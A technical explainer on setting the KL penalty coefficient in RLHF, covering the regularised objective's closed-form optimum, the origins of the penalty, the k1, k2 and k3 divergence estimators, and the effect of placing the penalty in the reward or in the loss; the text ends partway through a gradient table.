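# Setting the KL penalty coefficient in RLHF: fixed, adaptive and removed

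## What the KL penalty does and what its coefficient means

The KL penalty is a term that developers often add to the objective when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. It lowers the model's score for drifting from a fixed reference model, usually the checkpoint where training began. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL coefficient, β, sets how heavily that difference counts against the reward. The penalty became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits chat assistants to people's preferences, though several recipes for reasoning models dropped it in 2025.

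### The training step

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y\mid x)$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy. Each training step samples responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them, and updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

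In RLHF the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements. In the usual pipeline, as described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores whose differences predict their choices. For mathematics or code, a program can often compute the score instead, called a verifiable reward, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", kept the RLHF objective with its KL penalty and replaced only the reward model.

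Picking a token is a discrete choice, so nobody can differentiate the reward through the sampled text. Policy gradient methods get round this by differentiating the log-probability of what the model sampled:

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}\left[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\hat A$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the response did than expected. A positive advantage pushes the response's probability up and a negative one pushes it down.

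Most RLHF for language models uses one of two algorithms, PPO or GRPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced PPO, which takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples and clips the updates to keep those steps from changing the policy too much. It also trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but drops the value function. This is a considerable saving because a language model's value function is typically another network about the size of the policy. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to each prompt (64 in that paper) and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

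### The objective and its optimum

Write $\pi_{\rm ref}$ for the reference policy. The divergence of the policy from it, for one prompt, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. This is the reverse KL because it averages over the policy's own responses; the forward KL averages over the reference's. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. If a policy always gives one particular response, and the reference gives that response with probability $p$, the divergence is $-\log p$, which is 2.30 nats when $p = 0.1$ and 6.91 nats when $p = 0.001$.

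Training then aims to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})$$

averaged over prompts. β is a price, in units of reward per nat.

This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling so that the total is one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

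Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\rm ref})+\beta\log Z$. Put that in place of $r$ in the objective. The $\log\pi_{\rm ref}$ terms cancel, and what remains is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) instead uses a Lagrange multiplier to show that, at the optimum, $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ has the same value for every response, so moving probability from one response to another does not increase the objective.

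Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference", which is a fair picture. The odds between two responses show the tilt most plainly, because $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_1\mid x)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)}{\beta}\right)$$

### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 1 the weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272, their sum $Z$ is 1.172, and the second response ends up with probability 0.272/1.172, or about 0.23. The same arithmetic at smaller coefficients gives:

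| β | Optimal probability of the second response | KL from the reference (nats) | Penalty, β × KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

At β = 1 the optimal policy still gives the worse response more than three times in four, because shifting further toward the better one would increase the penalty more than the reward. A policy that always gave the better response would earn a reward of 1 but incur a KL penalty of 2.30, for an objective of −1.30, while the reference scores 0.10. At β = 0.1 the same policy incurs a penalty of only 0.23 and scores 0.77, almost the highest possible.

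The divergence is far from linear in β. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the divergence by more than five. Lowering β below 0.1 barely changes it, because the second response already has nearly all the probability and the divergence cannot exceed $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats.

### What the optimum implies for the coefficient

The optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged. A value such as β = 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) addresses this by normalising the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's samples, so that β is measured relative to one standard deviation of reward. Setting the mean to 0 is a convenience, since Rafailov et al. show that two reward functions have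 the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

The reference policy also limits which responses the optimal policy can give. If $\pi_{\rm ref}$ gives a response zero probability, multiplying by $\exp(r/\beta)$ leaves it at zero, whatever the reward. Language models end in a softmax, which practically never outputs an exact zero, so in practice an unlikely response needs a large reward advantage or a small β to become common. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a billion (a log-probability of −20.7 nats) and a reward of 1, while every other response has a reward of 0. The optimal policy would give that response at least half the time only if β were below about 0.048. The training loop would also have to sample the response at least once to find out that it was good.

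*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses to which the reference gives nonzero probability. If several responses tie for the highest reward, a tiny β and a β of zero can give different results. Suppose the reference gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two correct answers, which earn equal reward, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. With a tiny β, the optimal policy keeps the correct answers in their old proportion, giving them probabilities of about 0.75 and 0.25. Any split between them is optimal when β is zero, including one that drops one of the correct answers.

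Actual networks may not get that benefit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes right-or-wrong rewards when the network cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly and can only approximate it with the nearest distribution it can represent. At small β, any gain in the share of correct responses outweighs any loss of closeness to the reference. The network can represent a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one correct response, and such a policy is almost always right, so training tends towards it. The paper's prediction is qualitative and gives no measured threshold, but it is a good reason not to use the closed form to predict what a run will produce.

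Ziegler and colleagues measured that gap by training a small model (124 million parameters) against a known sentiment score and comparing it with an estimate of the optimal policy. They made the estimate by drawing many samples from the reference and reweighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After 2 million training samples, the trained policy earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, but longer training closed most of the difference. So how close a run gets to the optimum for a given β depends a good deal on how long it trains.

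### Where the penalty came from and what it is for

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and says that the language model literature largely rediscovered it. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought the penalty to sequence models. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, kept a fixed copy of it, then used reinforcement learning to teach a second copy some rules of music theory while penalising its divergence from the first. They also used the same method on strings that encode molecules. Their objective was $\mathbb E[r]/c-\mathrm{KL}$, and multiplying it by $c$ gives the modern objective with $c$ in place of β.

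Ziegler and colleagues then applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward model that they trained on human comparisons. They subtracted $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ from the reward of each response. This penalty averages β times the KL, and they named three purposes for it. It acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards variety. It keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model's scores are valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where they asked annotators to judge only style.

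The first purpose follows from splitting the penalty in two:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})=H(\pi)+\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\right]$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The other term favours text to which the reference assigns high probability. Neither term is enough alone. Jaques and colleagues considered a version that only added the reference's log-probability to the reward, whose optimal policy is deterministic, with one choice at every step. Ziegler and colleagues trained against the sentiment score with no KL penalty, once with an entropy bonus and once without. Both policies produced gibberish, made up of repeated adverbs and exclamation marks, which the sentiment classifier rated 99.97% positive.

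That result is also relevant to the second purpose. The classifier was trained on product reviews, and its training did not cover word salad. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy's output close to such text. A program that checks a sum has much less of this weakness, which is why, according to Lambert, the penalty plays a smaller role with verifiable rewards.

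The KL penalty can keep a policy's text coherent, but it cannot correct a faulty reward. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the policy remained regularised towards natural language. Annotators had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

### The Bayesian reading

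Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the closed form as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, which is what the original model should become given the reward. Training with the penalty is then variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by searching for the closest distribution in a tractable family. This follows from the identity $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, since maximising $J(\pi)$ minimises the divergence from the posterior. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same relation for sequences of actions, where a policy's shortfall from the best achievable objective equals β times its divergence from the optimal policy.

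On this reading, β sets how strongly to trust the reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by $\exp(1/\beta)$, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Using β = 0.1 with rewards of 0 and 1 therefore means treating the reward as nearly conclusive.

Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from it. They argue that the optimum of plain reward maximisation is a model that gives only its single best response, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. Other methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. They infer that the divergence, not reward maximisation, accounts for the success of RLHF. They are right about the optimum, except that the probability may be spread over several responses if they tie for best. Their inference about practice is less certain, because a finite run may not get near the optimum, and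 Lambert shows a GRPO run at β = 0 on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, that he considers healthy. Their view explains what the coefficient means, but they concede that it offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters such as β.

### Clipping is a different limit

PPO's clipping also restrains the policy, but it compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, whereas the KL penalty compares it with the reference model. Clipping uses the importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Schulman and colleagues suggest a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Once updates have raised the probability of a token with a positive advantage by 20%, raising it further on that batch no longer improves the objective. The next batch is drawn from the updated policy, so the ratio starts again at 1.

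Small policy changes can add up over many batches, even with clipping. A token with a probability of 0.01 that gains 20% on each batch passes 0.95 after 25 batches without leaving the clipping range. Clipping doesn't account for where the run began, whereas the KL penalty always measures the full distance from the reference.

The term "KL penalty" can be confusing because Schulman and colleagues also used it for a substitute for clipping that they tested. Their penalty measures divergence from the previous policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm old}\|\pi)$, so it limits the size of each step, as clipping does. On seven simulated robotics tasks it did somewhat worse than clipping, with a best normalised score of 0.74 against 0.82. That result is not evidence about whether a language model needs a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* has both a clipped ratio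 against the last sampling policy and a KL term against the reference, so setting β to zero there leaves the clipping in place.

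## Measuring the divergence from samples with k1, k2 and k3

The sum that defines $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})$ is too long to compute, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different responses of 100 tokens. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note that efficient algorithms exist for a few very simple kinds of model, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but see no reason to expect one for neural networks.

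Training code therefore works from sampled responses, adding up the log-ratios of their tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The policy's log-probabilities are available from generation, and one pass of the reference model over the finished response supplies the others. Averaged over the policy's responses, this sum is the sequence-level KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, also write it as an expected sum of token-level divergences:

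$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Small per-token differences add up over a long response. An average of 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so a KL figure means little unless you know whether it is per token or per response.

### Three estimates from one sample

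Most RLHF code takes its estimates from a short note by Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, who was also the first author of the PPO paper. Write $r=\pi_{\rm ref}/\pi$ for the ratio of the two models' probabilities for whatever the policy sampled. The three estimates are

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

An estimate is unbiased if its average over the policy's samples equals the true divergence. The k1 estimate is unbiased by definition, since the reverse KL is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$. Its drawback is that it is negative whenever the reference gives the sampled token a higher probability than the policy does, although the true divergence is never negative. If the distributions are close, k1 is negative on nearly half the samples, and the KL is the small remainder after large positive and negative values cancel.

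The other two estimates depend on a fact about $r$. Its average under the policy is always one:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]=\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}{\pi(y)}=\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y)=1$$

So $r-1$ averages zero, and adding it to k1 to get k3 leaves the mean unchanged, which makes k3 unbiased too. k3 is also never negative, because it equals the line $r-1$ minus the curve $\log r$, and the line is tangent to the curve at $r=1$ and never falls below it.

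The same fact gives the bias of k2. Expanding $r=e^{\log r}$ as a power series and setting its average to one gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})=\mathbb E_\pi[-\log r]=\mathbb E_\pi[k_2]+\tfrac16\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[(\log r)^3\big]+\dots$$

k2 leaves out the cubic and higher terms, which are tiny when every ratio is near one and can be large otherwise. Schulman reaches this result by a more general route. The mean of k2 belongs to a family of distances called f-divergences, which includes the KL, and he shows that it matches the KL to second order when the distributions are close.

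Statisticians call $r-1$ a control variate, meaning a quantity with a known average that tends to move against the error in an estimate. When the reference gives a sampled token a higher probability than the policy does, k1 is negative and $r-1$ is positive, and the signs swap when the reference gives it a lower probability. Adding any multiple $\lambda(r-1)$ to k1 keeps the estimate unbiased. The best multiple depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman uses $\lambda=1$, which guarantees a non-negative result.

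That choice doesn't guarantee a lower variance than k1. Amini and colleagues show that the covariance of k1 and $r-1$ is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL, from which it follows that

$$\mathrm{Var}[k_3]=\mathrm{Var}[k_1]+\mathrm{Var}[r]-2\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi)\big)$$

k3 is therefore the steadier estimate only as long as the variance of $r$ is less than twice the sum of the two divergences.

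### One token with two options

Suppose the next token can be only A or B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The ratio $r$ is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the true divergence is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9)+0.5\log(0.5/0.1)=0.511$ nats.

| Estimate | Value if A | Value if B | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 1.10 |
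| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 | 0.56 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 | 0.30 |

Averaging $n$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$. Reducing it to a tenth of the true divergence takes about 460 samples with k1 and about 34 with k3. The mean of k2 is 44% too high, and averaging more samples does not remove that error. With fewer than 18 samples, k2 is still more accurate than k1 because its standard deviation is half as large.

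These means hold only if the policy generated the tokens. PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, states that on tokens from any other source the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. In the example, if the reference had generated the tokens, A would come up nine times in ten and k3 would average 0.272, whereas the reverse KL is 0.511 and the forward KL is 0.368. k1 would average −0.368, which is visibly wrong because a KL divergence can't be negative. Sampling from a slightly out-of-date policy, or at a different temperature from the one used for scoring, causes a milder form of the same error. Amini and colleagues correct the mean for samples from an older policy by weighting each sample by its importance ratio.

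### When the advantage of k3 disappears

Schulman compared the three estimates on pairs of normal distributions with the same width and slightly different centres, drawing ten million samples for each pair. The table gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

| True KL (nats) | k1 bias | k1 s.d. | k2 bias | k2 s.d. | k3 bias | k3 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 20 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
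| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the true divergence is 0.005 nats, k3 has a fourteenth of the spread of k1, because near $r=1$ k1 changes in proportion to $r-1$ and k3 in proportion to $(r-1)^2$. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. Schulman concluded from the second pair that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

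The advantage of k3 over k1 also shrinks quickly as the divergence grows. In the second pair, at 0.5 nats, its standard deviation is only 15% lower. For normal distributions like these with a divergence of $D$ nats, the variance of k1 is $2D$ and that of k3 is $e^{2D}-1-2D$, which reproduces Schulman's figures. The two variances are equal at about 0.63 nats, slightly above the largest divergence he tried. At 2 nats, the standard deviation is 7.0 for k3 and 2.0 for k1.

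The exponential term in k3 becomes large on tokens that the policy has made rare and the reference has not. In another example with two options, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy now gives A 0.999 and B 0.001. The divergence is 0.685 nats. Sampling A gives a k3 of 0.19, and sampling B, for which $r$ is 500, gives 493. The standard deviation of k3 is 15.6, against 0.22 for k1. A batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing no B. The k3 estimate would then be 0.19, less than a third of the true value, and the samples would all be identical, so their spread would not reveal the error. On the same batch, k1 would give 0.692, which is close to the true value.

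Training can easily produce this situation, since a negative advantage pushes down the probability of tokens that may be quite ordinary under the reference. The opposite case, where a token is likely under the policy but very unlikely under the reference, is harmless because $r$ is close to zero and k3 is about k1 minus one.

### Error against sample size

Tang and Munos measured how the error of each estimate falls as the number of samples grows. They used a single choice among 100 options so that they could calculate the true divergence. They drew the reference's logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) from a standard normal distribution and added independent noise of the same size to get the policy's logits. They averaged the squared error over 100 simulations for each sample size.

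With few samples, k2 and k3 both had lower error than k1. With many, the error of k2 levelled off because of its bias, while the errors of k1 and k3 kept falling. Overall, k3 had lower error than k1. This agrees with Schulman's result, but the conditions were much the same as his. Noise of that size puts the policy roughly half a nat from the reference, where k3 should still be slightly more accurate than k1. The experiment didn't test a policy far from the reference.

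### Summing over the vocabulary

All three of Schulman's estimates look only at the token that the policy happened to pick. To pick it, though, the policy had to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the reference does the same when it scores the response. Amini and colleagues use these full distributions. For a sampled response they calculate the exact token-level KL at every position and add up the results:

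$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\rm RB}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. They call this a Rao-Blackwellised estimator, after a theorem in statistics. It replaces each token's k1 with the average k1 at that position, given the tokens before it. Averaging in this way keeps the mean the same and cannot raise the variance. Every term is an exact divergence, so the total is never negative either. In the example with A and B it gives 0.511 every time. In a longer response some randomness remains, because the sum still depends on which earlier tokens the policy sampled.

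The new estimator adds a modest amount of running time. It needs a sum over the whole vocabulary for each token, where k1 needs one subtraction, but generating the token already took a larger calculation over the same vocabulary. Amini and colleagues therefore find that the overall running time grows at the same rate with either estimator. The new estimator can take far more memory, because holding the full distributions for a 1,000-token response with a 100,000-token vocabulary means keeping 100 million numbers per model, where k1 needs 1,000. Processing a few positions at a time avoids this but makes the code more complex. Schulman gave simpler code as one reason for storing only the log-probability of the sampled token.

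To measure the gain, Amini and colleagues used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews as the reference. They trained a copy to write positive reviews, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a reinforcement learning loop. They drew 4,000 responses from the copy for each of 512 short prompts. The table shows the estimated sequence-level KL and its standard deviation, aggregated over the prompts.

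| Estimate | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3, on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k1 + λ(r − 1), fitted λ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Sum over the vocabulary | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Summing over the vocabulary lowered the standard deviation by about 30%, roughly as much as doubling the number of samples would. Fitting the best multiple of $r-1$ made no visible difference.

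k3 did far worse than k1, with sixteen times the spread. The instability was greatest for neutral and negative prompts. The trained model seldom wrote a negative review, but the original model had considered such reviews quite likely, so $r$ was enormous whenever one appeared. The mean was also too low by 0.48. Since k3 and k1 differ by exactly $r-1$, the average of $r$ over the samples must have been about 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues blame numerical instability in computing the ratio. Missed samples could have the same effect, as in the batch with no B: the rarest responses account for much of the average of $r$, and 4,000 draws may not include them.

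GRPO applies k3 to each token separately, so this is not a fair picture of how k3 behaves there. Over a whole response the token ratios multiply. If $r$ is 1.05 for every one of 200 tokens, the ratio for the response is about 17,000, and so is its k3, whereas the k3 values of the separate tokens add up to 0.24. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) proves that the sum over tokens is still an unbiased estimate of the sequence-level KL, because each token's ratio averages one whatever came before it. A single token that the policy has almost ruled out can still make the sum huge, but a long run of small differences can't.

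The sum over the vocabulary is the best of these options for reporting how far a policy has moved, where memory allows. Token-level k3 uses less memory and is a good substitute while the two models remain close. These results don't determine which estimate to train with, because training follows the gradient. Tang and Munos, and Shah and colleagues, show that an estimate with the right average value can have a derivative with the wrong average, because changing the policy's parameters also changes which responses it samples.

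## Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

Training code can subtract a KL estimate from the reward, as PPO-style code does, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. Both methods are meant to maximise the reward minus β times the reverse KL, but they produce different updates, and some combinations of estimate and placement don't limit the reverse KL at all. From here on, $r$ is the ratio $\pi_{\rm ref}/\pi$ and $R$ is the reward.

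### In the reward, as in PPO

A reward model scores a finished response, so PPO-style code assigns the score to the last token and gives every earlier token a reward of zero. It then subtracts β times k1 from the reward of each token, a step that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, write as

$$R'_t=R_t-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

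The log-probabilities in this formula are plain numbers, and the code does not differentiate them. Adding up the rewards from position $t$ to the end gives the return at $t$. Subtracting the value function's prediction gives the advantage, which multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ in the update. (Most PPO code uses a smoothed version of this difference.)

Suppose a response of three tokens receives a reward of 1, its k1 values are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, and β = 0.1. The token rewards are −0.02, 0.01 and 0.95, so the returns are 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95. If the value function predicted 0.9 for every token, the advantages are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05. The middle token receives a bonus of 0.01 because the reference gave it a higher probability than the policy did.

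### In the loss, as in GRPO

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage $\hat A$, which it calculates from the rewards alone. Leaving out the clipping, it minimises

$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\rm old}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\,\hat A-\beta\,k_{3,t}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\rm old}$ is the policy that generated the batch. On the first gradient step the two policies are the same, and differentiating their ratio gives $\nabla\log\pi$. For the penalty, $\nabla r=-r\,\nabla\log\pi$, so

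$$\nabla k_3=\nabla(r-1-\log r)=(1-r)\,\nabla\log\pi$$

Each token's $\nabla\log\pi$ therefore gets the weight $\hat A-\beta(1-r_t)$. For the same three tokens, the ratios are 0.82, 1.11 and 0.61, and with $\hat A=1$ the weights are 0.98, 1.01 and 0.96. Only a token's own ratio affects its weight, whereas in the PPO calculation the first token's advantage included the k1 of all three tokens.

### Two parts of one gradient

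The average of an estimate $f$ depends on the policy in two ways: $f$ contains $\pi$, and $\pi$ also determines how often each response comes up. The product rule, with $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gives one term for each:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[f]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[f\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]}_{\text{sampling term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla f\big]}_{\text{direct term}}$$

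Zhang and colleagues state this as a general theorem. Tang and Munos use it to analyse KL penalties, as do Shah and colleagues, and both groups call the two terms the score-function and path-wise derivatives.

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so a KL estimate in the loss contributes only the direct term. An estimate in the reward is a constant multiplying $\nabla\log\pi$, so it contributes only the sampling term. An unbiased estimate of the KL therefore gives the right gradient only if the omitted term is zero.

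One identity settles most of the cases. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ under the policy is zero, because probabilities always add up to one:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

All of this assumes on-policy samples. If the samples are off-policy, a KL estimate in the loss also needs an importance weight. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO lacks this weight.

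### Each estimate in each place

The reference doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so differentiating k1 leaves just $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages zero. In the loss, k1 therefore exerts no pull towards the reference, whatever the value of β, and only adds noise. For the same reason, k1's sampling term is the whole gradient of the reverse KL, and k1 in the reward is unbiased:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

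Differentiating k2 gives $-\log r\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is k1 times $\nabla\log\pi$. So k2 in the loss gives the same gradient as k1 in the reward on every sample. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* and recommend both forms. Although k2 is the only one of the three estimates with a biased value, it is also the only one that gives the reverse-KL gradient when differentiated. The equivalence applies only to the penalty by itself. According to Liu and colleagues, PPO-style code normalises the reward and penalty together, whereas a penalty in the loss is not normalised.

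With k3 in the loss, the weight is $1-r$. The 1 averages out, which leaves

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[-r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]=-\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL, which Tang and Munos call the reverse KL. The forward KL has the same minimum, at $\pi=\pi_{\rm ref}$, but balances differently against a reward. Tang and Munos point out that the restraint is a side effect of the control variate, $r-1$. Differentiating $k_1+\lambda(r-1)$ gives λ times the forward-KL gradient on average, so λ would set the strength of the penalty even though it has no effect on the estimate's average.

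Liu and colleagues describe k3 in the loss as a first-order approximation, since its weight, $1-r$, is close to the correct weight, $-\log r$, when $r$ is near one. The two weights diverge quickly as $r$ moves away from one. If the policy gives a response a thousand times the reference's probability, the correct weight is 6.9 and k3's is 0.999. If it gives the response a thousandth of the reference's probability, the correct weight is −6.9 and k3's is −999.

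k3 in the reward follows by subtraction. The average of k3 is the reverse KL, so its two terms add up to the reverse-KL gradient. The direct term is the forward-KL gradient, which means that the sampling term must be

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[k_3\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi)$$

Near the reference policy, the two gradients almost cancel, so there is very little penalty. Further away, the forward-KL gradient can be larger, and the update then goes in the wrong direction. Shah and colleagues note that putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient. For k3, the weights $r-1-\log r$ and $1-r$ add up to $-\log r$, which is k1.

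k2 in the reward is biased too. Its sampling term is the gradient of k2's own average minus the reverse-KL gradient, and near the reference those also nearly cancel. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives the same results as the other papers for all three estimates in the loss, so the derivations are not in dispute: *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) works them out separately for each token.

### The same gradients in numbers

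Take again the token with options A and B, to which the reference gives 0.9 and 0.1. The policy now gives A a probability $p$ set by one logit. Raising that logit changes $\log\pi(A)$ at the rate $1-p$ and $\log\pi(B)$ at the rate $-p$. If A carries a weight $c_A$ and B a weight $c_B$, the average gradient is

$$p(1-p)\,(c_A-c_B)$$

Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a negative value raises the probability of A and a positive value lowers it. In both columns below, the policy gives A too little probability, so the value should be negative.

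| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Policy (0.5, 0.5) | Policy (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | reverse KL | −0.549 | −0.396 |
| k1 in the loss | zero | 0 | 0 |
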